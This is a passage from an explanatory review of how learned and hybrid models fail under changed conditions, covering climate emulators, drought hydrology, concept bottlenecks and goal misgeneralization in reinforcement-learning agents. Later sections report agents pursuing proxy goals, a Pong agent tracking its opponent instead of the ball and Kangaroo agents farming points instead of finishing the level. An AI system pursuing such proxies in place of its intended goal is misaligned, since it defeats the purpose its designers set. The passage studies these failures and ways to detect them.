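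Kochkov and colleagues attempted 37 40-year simulations with NeuralGCM, using observed sea temperatures. Of these, 22 remained stable, and all 22 reproduced the warming of recent decades. They then raised the sea temperatures. With 1 or 2 °C of extra warming, the model showed some of the expected changes, but at 4 °C its response diverged from what physical models predict. The simulated climate also drifted over time. The solver's equations hold in a warmer climate, but the learned component still has to extrapolate. Its inputs include temperature and specific humidity, two of the variables that Beucler and colleagues replaced.

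Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) repeated the warming test with a later version of the model in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*. Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2026) had also trained this version on satellite measurements of rain. Its global averages were now closer to those of physics-based models. With seas 4 °C warmer, rainfall increased by 4.1% per degree, compared with 3.4% in the physics-based models, and the air near the surface warmed by 0.75 °C per degree of sea warming, compared with 1.05 °C. Chen and colleagues expected the air to warm somewhat less because the model lacks feedbacks from the land.

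The pattern of change was less convincing. In the physics-based models, the southern jet stream moved 0.38° of latitude towards the pole per degree of warming, while in NeuralGCM it moved 0.64° towards the equator. NeuralGCM also cooled the lower stratosphere too much. In recent decades the stratosphere cooled while the seas warmed. Rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss caused most of that cooling, but the model received neither as an input. Chen and colleagues think it learned the correlation with sea temperature instead, much as the river networks used temperature in place of sunlight.

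Omitting a cause doesn't always have the same effect. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) discusses a comparison in which one learned climate model, without carbon dioxide as an input, failed to reproduce the historical near-surface warming. An earlier version that received carbon dioxide reproduced the warming, but NeuralGCM and two other models mostly reproduced it without that input. The paper also reports better results in unfamiliar climates after hiding some variables during training and removing the global mean from the data. Removing the mean is another way to rewrite variables so that they shift less.

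### Choosing variables for a goal

In the cloud experiments, people who knew the physics chose the protective variables. Beucler and colleagues used thermodynamics to decide to divide humidity by its value at saturation, then checked in simulations of a warmer climate that the new variable shifted less. Because the simulations also contained the correct heating and moistening, the team could see that replacing temperature helped after all. With their method, someone still has to propose each replacement and have a way to test it in the new conditions.

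A goal may need rewriting for a similar reason. Suppose a program has to keep every pensioner's income above 1,000 euros a month. If prices double, the program can keep meeting its target while pensioners go without heating. Dividing income by a price index adjusts the target for inflation, much as using relative humidity adjusts for warming. But someone has to choose the goods in the index, and people may disagree about which to include, especially when new goods replace many of the old ones. Laboratory measurements can settle how much vapour saturated air holds, but we have no agreed theory of what people want that could settle which goods belong in the index or, more generally, which description of a goal will keep its meaning in new conditions.

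Beucler and colleagues treat a stable distribution as necessary but not sufficient for choosing a variable, since a constant would be perfectly stable but predict nothing. Suppose users approve of 80% of an AI assistant's answers both before and after it starts handling harder questions. The answers may be as useful as before, or users may have become less able to spot mistakes. The approval rate is the same either way, so someone would have to judge the harder answers by another standard, just as the climate modellers could check predictions against the simulated heating rates.

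## What happens when the structure is incomplete or bypassed?

Physics guided the choice of variables in the cloud experiments, but designers can't build in a process they don't know about or one that has never mattered in their records. Hydrologists in southeastern Australia faced this problem during the Millennium Drought, which affected more than 500,000 km² from 1997 to 2010.

### Less water from the same rain

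Fowler, Peel and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining changes in rainfall–runoff relationships during and after Australia's Millennium Drought*, report that in about half of the catchments studied, a given annual rainfall produced less river flow during the drought than before it, so the lack of rain alone could not explain how far the rivers fell. These catchments tended to be drier, flatter and less forested than the others. In the state of Victoria, more than half of them had still not recovered by 2017, despite wet years in 2010, 2011 and 2016.

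This drought was unusual for its length rather than for the amount of rain in any one year, since the records already contained individual years of low rainfall. Fowler and colleagues assessed 24 possible explanations and found 10 inconsistent with the evidence, 3 plausible and 11 plausible with reservations. They think the long drought lowered the groundwater and weakened its connection to the streams. Rising evaporation and small private dams probably contributed too.

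This resembles the earlier snowpack example. The relation between a year's rain and a year's flow changed, but the relation between rain, groundwater and flow may have stayed the same. A model can use that second relation only if it includes groundwater that can decline for years. *Symptoms of performance degradation during multi-annual drought* reports that, in 155 Australian catchments, five commonly used models got worse on most measures during the drought and predicted too much flow. Bohl and colleagues suspect that missing processes also limit models in snow-dominated catchments.

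### Calibrated on wet years, used on dry ones

Tests on longer Australian records show the same tendency. Vaze and co-workers (2010) picked four dry and four wet periods in each of 61 catchments, calibrated four mechanistic models on each period, and ran each calibrated model on the other seven. *Regionalising hydrologic response under a changing climate* (2011), a presentation at the International Association of Hydrological Sciences, summarizes the result. Models calibrated on more than 20 years of data were generally usable if mean annual rainfall changed by less than 15%. Transferring models from a wet period to a dry one was harder than the reverse.

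In *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012) moved a ten-year window through the record one year at a time instead of choosing the periods in advance. They calibrated three models on each window and tested them on every window that did not overlap with it. With 216 catchments and up to 156 tests in each, they could separate the loss of accuracy ordinarily caused by moving to another decade from the loss caused by a different climate.

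When the models were tested on a decade with rainfall similar to that of their calibration decade, their error was 18% to 20% higher than when they were calibrated directly on the test decade. When the calibration decade was 15% wetter than the test decade, the increase was about 30% for two of the models and 40% for the third. Models calibrated on wetter decades generally predicted too much flow, and those calibrated on drier decades too little. Differences in temperature had no comparable effect on the overall error, probably because water limits evaporation in this region more than heat does.

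Small errors in estimating evaporation cause large errors in predicted flow here because little of the rain reaches the rivers. In a catchment with 860 mm of rain and 120 mm of flow, the median values in the study, about 740 mm goes elsewhere, mostly into the air. A model that underestimates this loss by 3% overestimates the flow by 22 mm, or 18%.

But the averages hide large differences between catchments. On the Rose River, the model performed about equally well whichever decade Coron and colleagues used for calibration. On Pranjip Creek, the simulations fell almost exactly in order of how wet their calibration decades had been. The team could not find a catchment characteristic that explained the size of the effect, though the effect was largest where little of the rain became flow.

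### Many parameter sets fit the same record

These tests evaluate a set of equations together with one choice of parameters. Often many other choices would have fitted the calibration record equally well, which hydrologists call equifinality. Suppose a catchment's annual flow follows

$$Q = a\,(P - L),$$

where $P$ is the year's rain, $L$ is the amount lost before any water reaches the river, and $a$ is the share of the remainder that gets there. The table compares two invented parameter sets, in millimetres.

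| Parameters | Flow at 950 mm of rain | At 1,000 mm | At 1,050 mm | At 700 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0.40$, $L=500$ | 180 | 200 | 220 | 80 |
| $a=0.25$, $L=200$ | 187.5 | 200 | 212.5 | 125 |

If the record contains only years with 950 to 1,050 mm of rain, the two sets' predictions never differ by more than 7.5 mm, so measurement errors of 10 mm a year could easily make the wrong set fit better. But in a year with 700 mm of rain, the second set predicts over 50% more water than the first. If the first set is correct, a modeller who chose the second would see its predictions fail in the drought and might wrongly blame the equation.

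*Simulating runoff under changing climatic conditions* (Fowler, Peel and colleagues, 2016) examines how often this happens. The team applied five mechanistic models to 86 Australian catchments, which gave 430 combinations. For each catchment, the dry period was the seven consecutive years with the lowest flow, and the non-dry period was all the other years. The team first ran the usual test, calibrating on the non-dry period and checking on the dry one. They then searched for parameter sets that did well in both periods by tracing the Pareto front, which consists of the sets that no other set can beat in one period without scoring lower in the other.

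On the Rocky River in South Australia, the IHACRES rainfall-runoff model had a Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE) of 0.84 in the non-dry period when calibrated on that period, but only 0.58 in the dry period. When calibrated on the dry period, it scored 0.83 there and 0.62 in the non-dry period. Yet several parameter sets between these extremes scored above 0.8 in both periods, so the usual test of calibrating on one period and evaluating on the other had made a capable model look inadequate.

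| KGE required in both periods | Failed the usual test | A suitable parameter set existed | No suitable set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 282 of 430 | 155 | 127 |
| 0.8 | 347 of 430 | 120 | 227 |

Calibration, rather than the equations, caused more than half of the failures at the lower standard and about a third at the higher one. A modeller who chose the best of the five models for each catchment would still have found no suitable parameter set in 12 of the 86 catchments at the lower standard and 30 at the higher one. Errors in the data may explain some of these cases.

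But the search used flow measured during the dry years, and a modeller preparing for a future drought doesn't yet have measurements from that drought. The result shows that suitable parameters existed, but not that anyone could have identified them beforehand. Fowler and colleagues present their search as a way to criticize existing tests and do not recommend it as a calibration method. They also judge the models only on their simulated flow, so a parameter set could pass by getting the right flow from the wrong processes.

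### A store that empties every year

Better parameters can't help if the equation omits whatever changed. Suppose 700 mm of rain gave 80 mm of flow in an isolated dry year, but only 40 mm in a year near the end of a long drought. The equation above gives one flow for each amount of rain, so no choice of $a$ and $L$ can reproduce both years.

Adding a store does not necessarily solve this. In the one-store model from the beginning of this report, at 8 °C, 60% of the stored water flows out each year and 40% evaporates. That leaves nothing, so the store starts each year holding only the previous year's rain. As a result, a ten-year drought affects the next year's flow no more than a single dry year would.

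A groundwater store that gains 100 mm in a normal year and loses a tenth of its contents each year settles at 1,000 mm. If the annual gain falls to 60 mm, the store drops only to 960 mm after one year, but to about 702 mm after thirteen, a loss of nearly a third.

*Many Commonly Used Rainfall-Runoff Models Lack Long, Slow Dynamics* (Fowler, Knoben and colleagues, 2020) reports that real groundwater behaved much more like the second store, and the models more like the first. The team compared five common models in 38 catchments with water levels in 19 boreholes and satellite measurements of gravity, which reveal changes in a region's total mass of water. The measurements declined gradually through the 13-year drought. The simulated stores went from high to low every year, so they had little room to fall further when the drought began. Fowler and colleagues conclude that hydrologists should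 not use these models to project river flow in a drying climate.

This is compatible with the 2016 result. A parameter set may score well by matching the average flow of seven dry years without reproducing the slow decline underground. If so, it could still fail in a longer drought.

Zhang, Fowler and Peel, in *Can conceptual rainfall-runoff models capture multi-annual storage dynamics?*, tried to identify the missing parts. They proposed that a model needs a store for long-term changes, that this store must not feed the river directly, and that water must be able to leave it by another route, such as evaporation. They tested 46 models in three catchments where storage had declined during the drought, and checked whether river flow recovered slowly after an artificial drought. Five of the nine models with all three features passed both tests, compared with one of the other 37.

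Three catchments are a small sample, but the difference is large. Kollet (2026), an editor of the journal that published the full study, writes that calibration generally did not fix the failing models and could lead to massive overfitting. Four of the nine complete models also failed. They had a suitable store, but restrictive equations or calibration settings sometimes kept it from behaving like a slow store.

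### When a network changes the parameters every day

In a hybrid model, a neural network can make built-in equations ineffective without removing any of them. Suppose the true outflow from a store is $Q = S^2/100$, but the designer has built in the simpler rule $Q = kS$. With a fixed $k$, the rule is wrong for most values of $S$. But if a network can reset $k$ every day, it can reproduce the true outflow exactly by setting $k = S/100$. At 10 mm of storage, $k$ is 0.1 and the flow is 1 mm. At 50 mm, $k$ is 0.5 and the flow is 25 mm. The designer's rule then no longer determines how flow depends on storage.

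Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, measured how much this happens. Their hybrids work like the one Bohl and colleagues tested, except that the LSTM can reset every parameter of the water stores each day. The LSTM can't add flow directly, which makes this one of the more tightly constrained hybrid designs. The hybrids still conserve water, but the network has a lot of control over where the water goes and when it leaves.

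They measure variability with entropy,

$$H(X) = -\int p(x)\,\ln p(x)\,dx,$$

where $p(x)$ describes how often each value occurs over the test period. For a parameter rescaled to run from 0 to 1, even use of the whole range gives an entropy of 0. Even use of only a hundredth of the range gives $\ln 0.01$, or about −4.6. A steadier parameter therefore has a lower entropy, and one that never changed would have an entropy of minus infinity.

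Álvarez Chaves and colleagues calculate the entropy of the LSTM's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes each day before producing its output. They don't add up the entropy of the parameters because each additional parameter that barely varies lowers the total, which would make the comparison unfair to models with few parameters. All the networks in a comparison have hidden states of the same length. The reference is an LSTM that predicts flow without any stores. If the equations make the task easier, the LSTM attached to them should have lower entropy than the reference.

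They first tried the method on artificial rivers, using real British weather but calculating the "observed" flow from a single store with known parameters. Given the correct equations, the LSTM found the true parameters and kept them almost constant. Given a wrong outflow equation or an unnecessary second store, it varied the parameters between high and low flow to compensate. Given the correct equations with one superfluous parameter, it set that parameter to zero. All these hybrids predicted the flow almost perfectly, so accuracy could not be used to identify which had the right equations. Entropy could, because it was below the reference for the correct equations and above it for the wrong ones.

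### A nonsensical model that predicts well

They then turned to 671 real catchments in Great Britain and three sets of equations. SHM is a simplified version of HBV, and Bucket has one store. They designed the third, Nonsense, to be physically implausible. Its rain first enters the deep store that should release water most slowly, then moves up into the soil, and from there into the river.

| Model | Median entropy of the LSTM's hidden state |
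|---|---|
| LSTM alone | −151.2 |
| Hybrid Nonsense | −128.2 |
| Hybrid SHM | −113.1 |
| Hybrid Bucket | −111.0 |

All three hybrids predicted flow much better than the same equations with fixed parameters, but none did better overall than the LSTM alone, which also had the lowest entropy in 91% of the 671 catchments. The conventional equations of SHM had the lowest entropy in only 8.

In catchment 73014, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues examined how the Nonsense hybrid predicted so well. The LSTM had set the parameters so that the amount of water in the deep store hardly changed, which effectively removed that store from the model. It also kept the soil's capacity close to the amount of water already in the soil, so new water overflowed at once straight to the river and the soil store had little effect either. The rest of the model worked roughly like a single store with a delay.

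The SHM hybrid similarly did not use its slow groundwater store in the same catchment. The equations had already predicted the flow well with fixed parameters, and the hybrid's predictions were much the same. Comparing only predicted and measured flow would therefore not have revealed that part of the hybrid's structure was unused. In principle, a hybrid could also have a groundwater store suited to a long drought and not use it.

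The names of the stores can also mislead. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues cite earlier work in which hybrids with unrealistic equations still produced internal values that correlated well with independent data on quantities they had not been trained to predict. This kind of correlation is often the main evidence that a hybrid's "soil" store behaves like soil.

The Nonsense hybrid shows that low entropy can mean either that the equations are good or only that they are easy to turn into something else. The comparison with the LSTM alone is also imperfect, because setting several parameters is a different task from predicting a single flow. The results from the artificial rivers are somewhat reassuring on this point, since the correct equations did lower the entropy there.

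The study also was not designed to test a change of climate. Its models were trained on 1980 to 1997 and tested on 1998 to 2008, periods that were not chosen to contrast. It shows that networks bypass structure, but not how much accuracy they lose in unfamiliar conditions as a result. The hybrid that Bohl and colleagues tested lost little accuracy under warming, and its network could change only two parameters from day to day. Tighter limits like these give a network fewer ways to bypass the equations, but they can reduce accuracy. When Álvarez Chaves and colleagues let the LSTM vary just one of SHM's eight parameters, the model was only slightly more accurate than with all eight fixed, and the LSTM's entropy was even higher than in the full hybrid.

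The same group described the problem more bluntly at a conference in May 2026. In *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?*, Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026) say that the learned part tends to overwrite the built-in structure "silently", and that calling a hybrid interpretable because of the constraints in its design is "risky at best". They also see a use for this behaviour, because if a network repeatedly switches off the same store, hydrologists may learn that a simpler model would describe the catchment better.

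### Extra information in named concepts

Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem with concept bottleneck models, which make decisions in two stages. The first stage estimates a set of concepts that people have named, and the second makes the decision from those estimates alone. When diagnosing from an X-ray, for example, one concept might be whether there is fluid around the lung. The design is supposed to guarantee that the decision depends only on the named concepts. Researchers have also built agents with this kind of bottleneck.

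The guarantee can fail because the concept estimates are usually probabilities, whose exact values can contain information about something else. This is called concept leakage. In the earlier X-ray example, chest tubes revealed a collapsed lung. Suppose that for patients without fluid, the first stage gives a probability of fluid of 0.02 if there is no tube and 0.08 if there is one. Both values correctly indicate no fluid, so checking the concept would find no mistakes. But the second stage can diagnose a collapsed lung whenever the value is above 0.05, thereby relying on the tube, which is not one of the concepts.

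A designer can block this route by rounding every estimate to yes or no before the second stage receives it. But rounding also discards legitimate information about uncertainty, and it lowers accuracy if the list of concepts omits something needed for the diagnosis. Other routes also remain open. Twenty yes-or-no concepts allow about a million combinations, so the first stage could still signal the tube by giving a wrong answer on a concept that rarely matters. Checking the concepts might catch this.

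Another option is to train the first stage only on the concept labels and then freeze it. Training then never rewards it for encoding the tube to improve the diagnosis, but the concept estimates might still differ slightly between patients with and without a tube, and the second stage could learn to use that difference. A designer can also add a separate channel for information that the concepts don't cover. This reduces the pressure on the model to encode that information in the concepts, and the designer can measure how much the diagnosis changes when the channel is switched off.

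### Checking whether a system uses its structure

A diagram of a model shows which structure its designer built in, but the trained model may not use it. The Nonsense hybrid shows that high accuracy doesn't prove a model uses its built-in structure, so researchers have to measure that use directly.

A modeller can test a hybrid river model by fixing each parameter at its average and running the model again. In the example with $Q = kS$, fixing $k$ at 0.3 gives a flow of 3 mm instead of 1 mm at the low water level, and 15 mm instead of 25 mm at the high one. The size of these errors shows how much the daily adjustments contributed. Some adjustments may be legitimate, for instance if plants take up more water in summer, so the modeller also has to check when and why the parameters change. If the model includes a groundwater store, the modeller can compare its level with water levels measured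 in boreholes over several years, as Fowler and colleagues did.

With a concept bottleneck, a tester can add a chest tube to an X-ray without changing any of the named concepts and see whether the diagnosis changes. If an agent has a built-in variable for the coin's position, the tester can do the reverse, changing the variable but not the image. If the agent still runs to the right-hand end, the coin variable is not controlling where it goes.

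## Does built-in structure change the goal an agent learns?

To find out what an agent pursues, researchers have to put two possible goals in different places and see which one it reaches. Several reinforcement-learning studies have done this, some with hundreds of agents, but they mostly varied the training rather than the causal structure. The studies that built in causal structure mostly reported scores, which don't show whether a failing agent lacked the ability to reach the intended goal or was pursuing a different one.

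### Colour channels and random seeds

Every network has some built-in structure, such as the way it receives colour, even if nobody chose that structure with goals in mind. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and it later preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The agent received each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green grids and dark in the blue one, so the agent could find the line through the red grid, the green grid or both.

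Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to study this preference. Shrinking the original images for the network had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew both objects in pure colours to remove this possible bias and used small mazes without dead ends, which cut the training time from 40 GPU hours per agent to 40 minutes.

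The experiment measured competence and preference separately. Competence was the average number of steps to reach either object, about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. Preference was the share of 1,000 test mazes in which the agent reached a given object first. Agents heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so a score of 80% counted as a full preference.

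In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, but several equally competent agents had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. When the line was blue, some agents became less competent.

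Different agents had probably learned to use different colour channels. An agent that relies on the red channel can see a yellow gem but not a green line, while one that relies on the green channel can see both, and the line also has the familiar shape. With plain black backgrounds, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. An agent's choice in that test explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, so the colour channel mattered a great deal but was not the only factor.

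Of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one competently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The agents had the same architecture, reward and kind of training maze, so testing one agent may not reveal the goal that another run of the same procedure would produce.

### Which features agents learn to value

In a later maze experiment, shape usually mattered more than colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object such as a red cross, then trained some of them to reach a second object. They trained 108 agents this way and another 190 with a distracting object in the maze. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first or whether it ran out of time.

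The agents never had to choose between two rewarded objects during training, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This consistency makes it reasonable to speak of an agent's learned objective, at least as a description of its choices.

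The cross was the most influential feature and black was the least influential, perhaps because the walls were also black. Brown and Young link the influence of shape to earlier evidence that convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, favour shape. But the agents that preferred the yellow gem also used convolutional networks. The two experiments differed in image size, network design and objects, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the preference.

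Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's other feature. For example, training on a red diamond and then a red cross strengthened the preference for red but produced a much weaker preference for crosses than training on a red cross alone.

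Brown and Young predict these effects with a method they call latent policy gradients. It describes an agent's preferences by ten numbers, $w$, instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. An object with features $\phi$ has value $v = \phi \cdot Sw$, where the matrix $S$ describes how strongly each feature drives learning and how training on one feature affects others. Given objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability of reaching $a$ first is

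$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1},$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. The method simulates training by adjusting $w$ to make the agent more likely to reach the current goal $g$. Without a distractor, $w$ settles at

$$w_{\rm new} = w_{\rm old} + \frac{1/\tau - \phi_g \cdot S w_{\rm old}}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g\rVert^2}\,S^{T}\phi_g .$$

Here $1/\tau$ is the goal's value after training, which is 1.43 with the fitted parameters. For an agent trained on a red cross, the formula gives a blue cross a value of 0.57 and a red diamond a value of −0.94. The agent should therefore reach the blue cross first in 56% of mazes, the red diamond first in 12%, and neither in 32%.

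The numerator also explains why a shared feature inhibits new learning. An untrained agent assigns a red cross a value of −1.38, so training has to raise it by 2.82. After training on a red diamond, the agent already assigns a red cross a value of about −0.04. The second stage therefore changes $w$ only about half as much, and crosses gain less value.

The method used 57 fitted numbers shared by all 298 agents and correctly predicted the preferred object in 88% of the pairs without a near-tie. A version that ignored everything before the last training stage was right in 77%, and one that used both stages but ignored their order was right in 87%. Order therefore had a real but small effect overall.

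These results suggest that designers can influence which proxy an agent learns without changing its reward. But Brown and Young used one network design and one seed per agent, and they estimated $S$ from the behaviour of trained agents, so the method doesn't predict preferences from the architecture alone. The "neither" outcome also includes both agents that got lost and agents that weren't seeking either object.

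### Imitators that copy the wrong cause

The influences described so far, such as colour encoding and earlier goals, have nothing to do with the causes of reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) was an early attempt to add causal structure deliberately. In imitation learning, a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose it learns to drive from images showing a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking in the recordings, so the network may learn to brake only when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network may not brake for a pedestrian.

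In one experiment, identical networks learned from the same expert demonstrations of five control tasks and video games. Some also received as input the expert's previous action, which tends to resemble the next one. These networks earned less reward than the others when they acted for themselves, and they either needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward in play.

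Their remedy restricts which variables a policy may use. A mask $G$ has a 1 for each variable the policy may use and a 0 for each of the others, so $n$ variables give $2^n$ possible masks. They trained a single network with randomly chosen masks so it could act under any of them. They then ran it in the environment under different masks, estimated from the rewards which variables helped, and kept the best mask.

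In the two simplest tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the correct variables and bring reward close to that of networks that had never seen the previous action. The same kind of network did clearly worse with every variable switched on, even though it had trained with random masks. Being able to restrict the variables was not enough without a way to choose the right ones, and the trial runs supplied information for that choice that the demonstrations lacked. The method worked less well when the inputs mixed several variables together, as image pixels do.

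These experiments measured reward, and the failures look more like lost competence than goal misgeneralization. A car that waits for its own brake light before braking is driving badly, and there is no reason to think it is skilfully pursuing another goal.

### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

Concept bottlenecks make it easier to see which variables an agent uses. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that list the objects on the screen and calculate relations such as distances and speeds. A small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the team then converts it into a decision tree that people can read. On nine Atari games, these agents scored about as well as ordinary ones or better, but they had human guidance about which concepts to use and, in some games, extra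 rewards.

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. An unguided agent's decision tree showed that it moved according to the distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game makes the opponent follow the ball, so their vertical positions had a correlation above 0.99. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, both the bottleneck agents and the ordinary ones fell to the level of random play.

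The agent learned the shortcut despite the bottleneck. Concept leakage was not the cause, because the opponent's position was one of the named variables and the agent received its correct value from the game's memory. A person fixed this by removing the opponent from the list of objects. Agents trained without it could play both the ordinary game and the version with the invisible opponent. The bottleneck made the shortcut easy to find and remove, but a person still had to recognize that the agent should not rely on the opponent's position.

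When the opponent disappears, the agent's performance falls to the level of random play. Delfosse and colleagues call this goal misalignment, but their scores show a loss of competence and don't establish that the goal is misaligned. A second test, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, could be more informative. An agent whose goal is to line up with the opponent would hold its paddle level with the stationary one, while an agent that had only lost track of the ball might move erratically. The study reports scores for these tests but doesn't compare the paddles' positions, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

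In another game, Kangaroo, the team did measure the intended goal directly. The player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns more points. The ordinary agents and the unguided bottleneck agents scored well without finishing the level. After the team added a reward for getting closer to the baby, the guided agents always finished the level. But the added reward corrected a faulty one, so this result doesn't show that the bottleneck gave the agents a better goal.

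### What followed the Pong result

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested whether agents rely on shortcuts in other games. They changed 17 Atari games in about 30 ways, mostly to make them easier. In one version of Freeway, for example, the cars stop moving, so the player's chicken can simply cross the road. Every type of agent did worse on average in the changed games, but 128 people who played a selection of them adapted much better.

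The bottleneck agents lost the least, about 20% of their score, which is the best evidence here that named objects help an agent stay competent. But the agents that lost the least didn't necessarily score the highest, and IMPALA, an ordinary deep agent, still averaged above expert human level in the changed games. Failing an easier game suggests that an agent relied on a shortcut, but it doesn't show whether the agent was pursuing a proxy goal.

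Others have tried to recover the causes themselves. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) points out that listing objects does not break the correlation between the ball and the opponent's paddle. The paper's program, COMET, searches the game's memory for equations that predict how each object moves. In Pong, it produced the rule that the opponent moves at the ball's speed. The opponent actually moves up or down depending on where the ball is, but the wrong rule is simpler and nearly always fits.

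COMET made much the same mistake as the agents it was meant to help. Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed to see how the opponent responds, or asking a language model which rule makes more sense. Either would add information missing from the recorded play. Dillies and colleagues checked the extracted models but did not report training an agent on them.

Later researchers have mostly continued to judge these designs by performance. For example, *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2025) reports that its agent learned faster and scored higher than other leading agents in environments with many objects.

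### Robots that receive their goal as an input

Goal-conditioned agents avoid part of the problem because they receive a description of the goal along with their observations. *DSAP* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studies what happens when a hidden factor affects both the observations and the goal. In its example, a robot learns to lift a cube and then has to lift a sphere. The object's shape changes both what the robot observes and what the goal state looks like.

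The DSAP method learns a causal graph of how actions and variables affect the next state. It uses the graph to filter the robot's observations and also gives the graph to the policy as an extra input. The experiments also included a version with a deliberately wrong graph and one without the filtering stage. The table gives success rates in simulated tasks with changed objects or greater friction, averaged over ten random seeds.

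| Version | Lift | Wipe | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned graph | 94.6% | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| Deliberately wrong graph | 77.4% | 75.6% | 81.3% |
| No filtering stage | 69.6% | 71.8% | 58.3% |

The learned graph outperformed the wrong one in all three tasks, which is some of the most direct evidence that correct causal content helps an agent. But the wrong graph also outperformed no filtering, so part of the improvement may come from simply having the extra stage. In the stacking task, the wrong graph achieved about 23 of the full method's 32 percentage points of improvement. Results varied by roughly 5 to 13 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

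Wang and colleagues measured only reward and success, not which goal a robot pursued when it failed. Their method also takes the goal as given, so they didn't test whether causal structure helps an agent learn the intended goal from reward.

### Mixing in levels that separate the goals

The evidence for varying the training levels is more direct. Langosco and colleagues ran CoinRun experiments with some randomly placed coins, counting capability failures on levels with the coin in its usual position and goal misgeneralization on levels with randomly placed coins.

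Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and randomizing it in more levels reduced it further. Because an agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, the paper also estimates how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even agents that had never trained with a randomly placed coin missed it less often than that, so they had probably learned some attraction to the coin.

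A little variation does not always help this much. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese placed randomly within a region in the upper right corner of a maze. Enlarging the region helped, but agents kept using the location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The corner no longer predicted exactly where the cheese was, but going there still brought the agents close to it.

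### Searching for the levels where the agent fails

With random variation, a designer has to include enough of the right levels without necessarily knowing which proxy the agent will learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a method that searches for them. It uses regret, the same measure as in Richens and Everitt's theorem, here for a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

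Ordinary training maximizes average reward over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax regret instead looks for the policy whose regret is lowest on the mixture $\Lambda$ that is worst for it:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda\, G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

In the earlier example with 20 separating levels among 1,000, pursuing the proxy barely lowers the average reward but can lower the reward in one of those 20 by a full point. An adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret would therefore use only those 20, and the agent would have to learn the intended goal to do well.

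Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy's worst-case regret over a set of levels is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, then its expected reward on any mixture of those levels is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The proof assumes the agent can see the whole level. The guarantee is weaker for agents that see only part of it, because even the best policy may have unavoidable regret.

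In practice, they approximate the adversary with a store of difficult levels. The first method, a form of prioritized level replay, works as follows:

1. Sometimes it draws new levels from the ordinary training mixture and estimates the agent's regret on each, without training on them.
2. At other times it picks levels from the store, trains the agent on them and updates their regret estimates.
3. It keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret and discards the others.

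This method can only reuse levels it has already drawn. A second method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the changed versions whose estimated regret is high.

The team compared both methods with ordinary training in three maze games. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner was a proxy for reaching the cheese. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, so the agent could learn to pursue the dish instead. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests game. The team checked that misgeneralizing agents still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal when the two goals required different actions, which is evidence that they had kept their skills.

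In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal when 1% of levels distinguished it from the proxy, while ordinary training needed about 10%. The best version of ACCEL was robust in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

However, that version calculated the best possible score in each level with a separate algorithm, and such algorithms are rarely available outside simple games. The more practical version compares the agent's current score with its highest previous score in that level. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and the agent has never opened more than one chest because it keeps collecting keys. If it opens one chest again, its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. The method may then discard a level that would have corrected the agent. In the keys-and-chests game, ACCEL with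 these estimates did worse than ordinary training.

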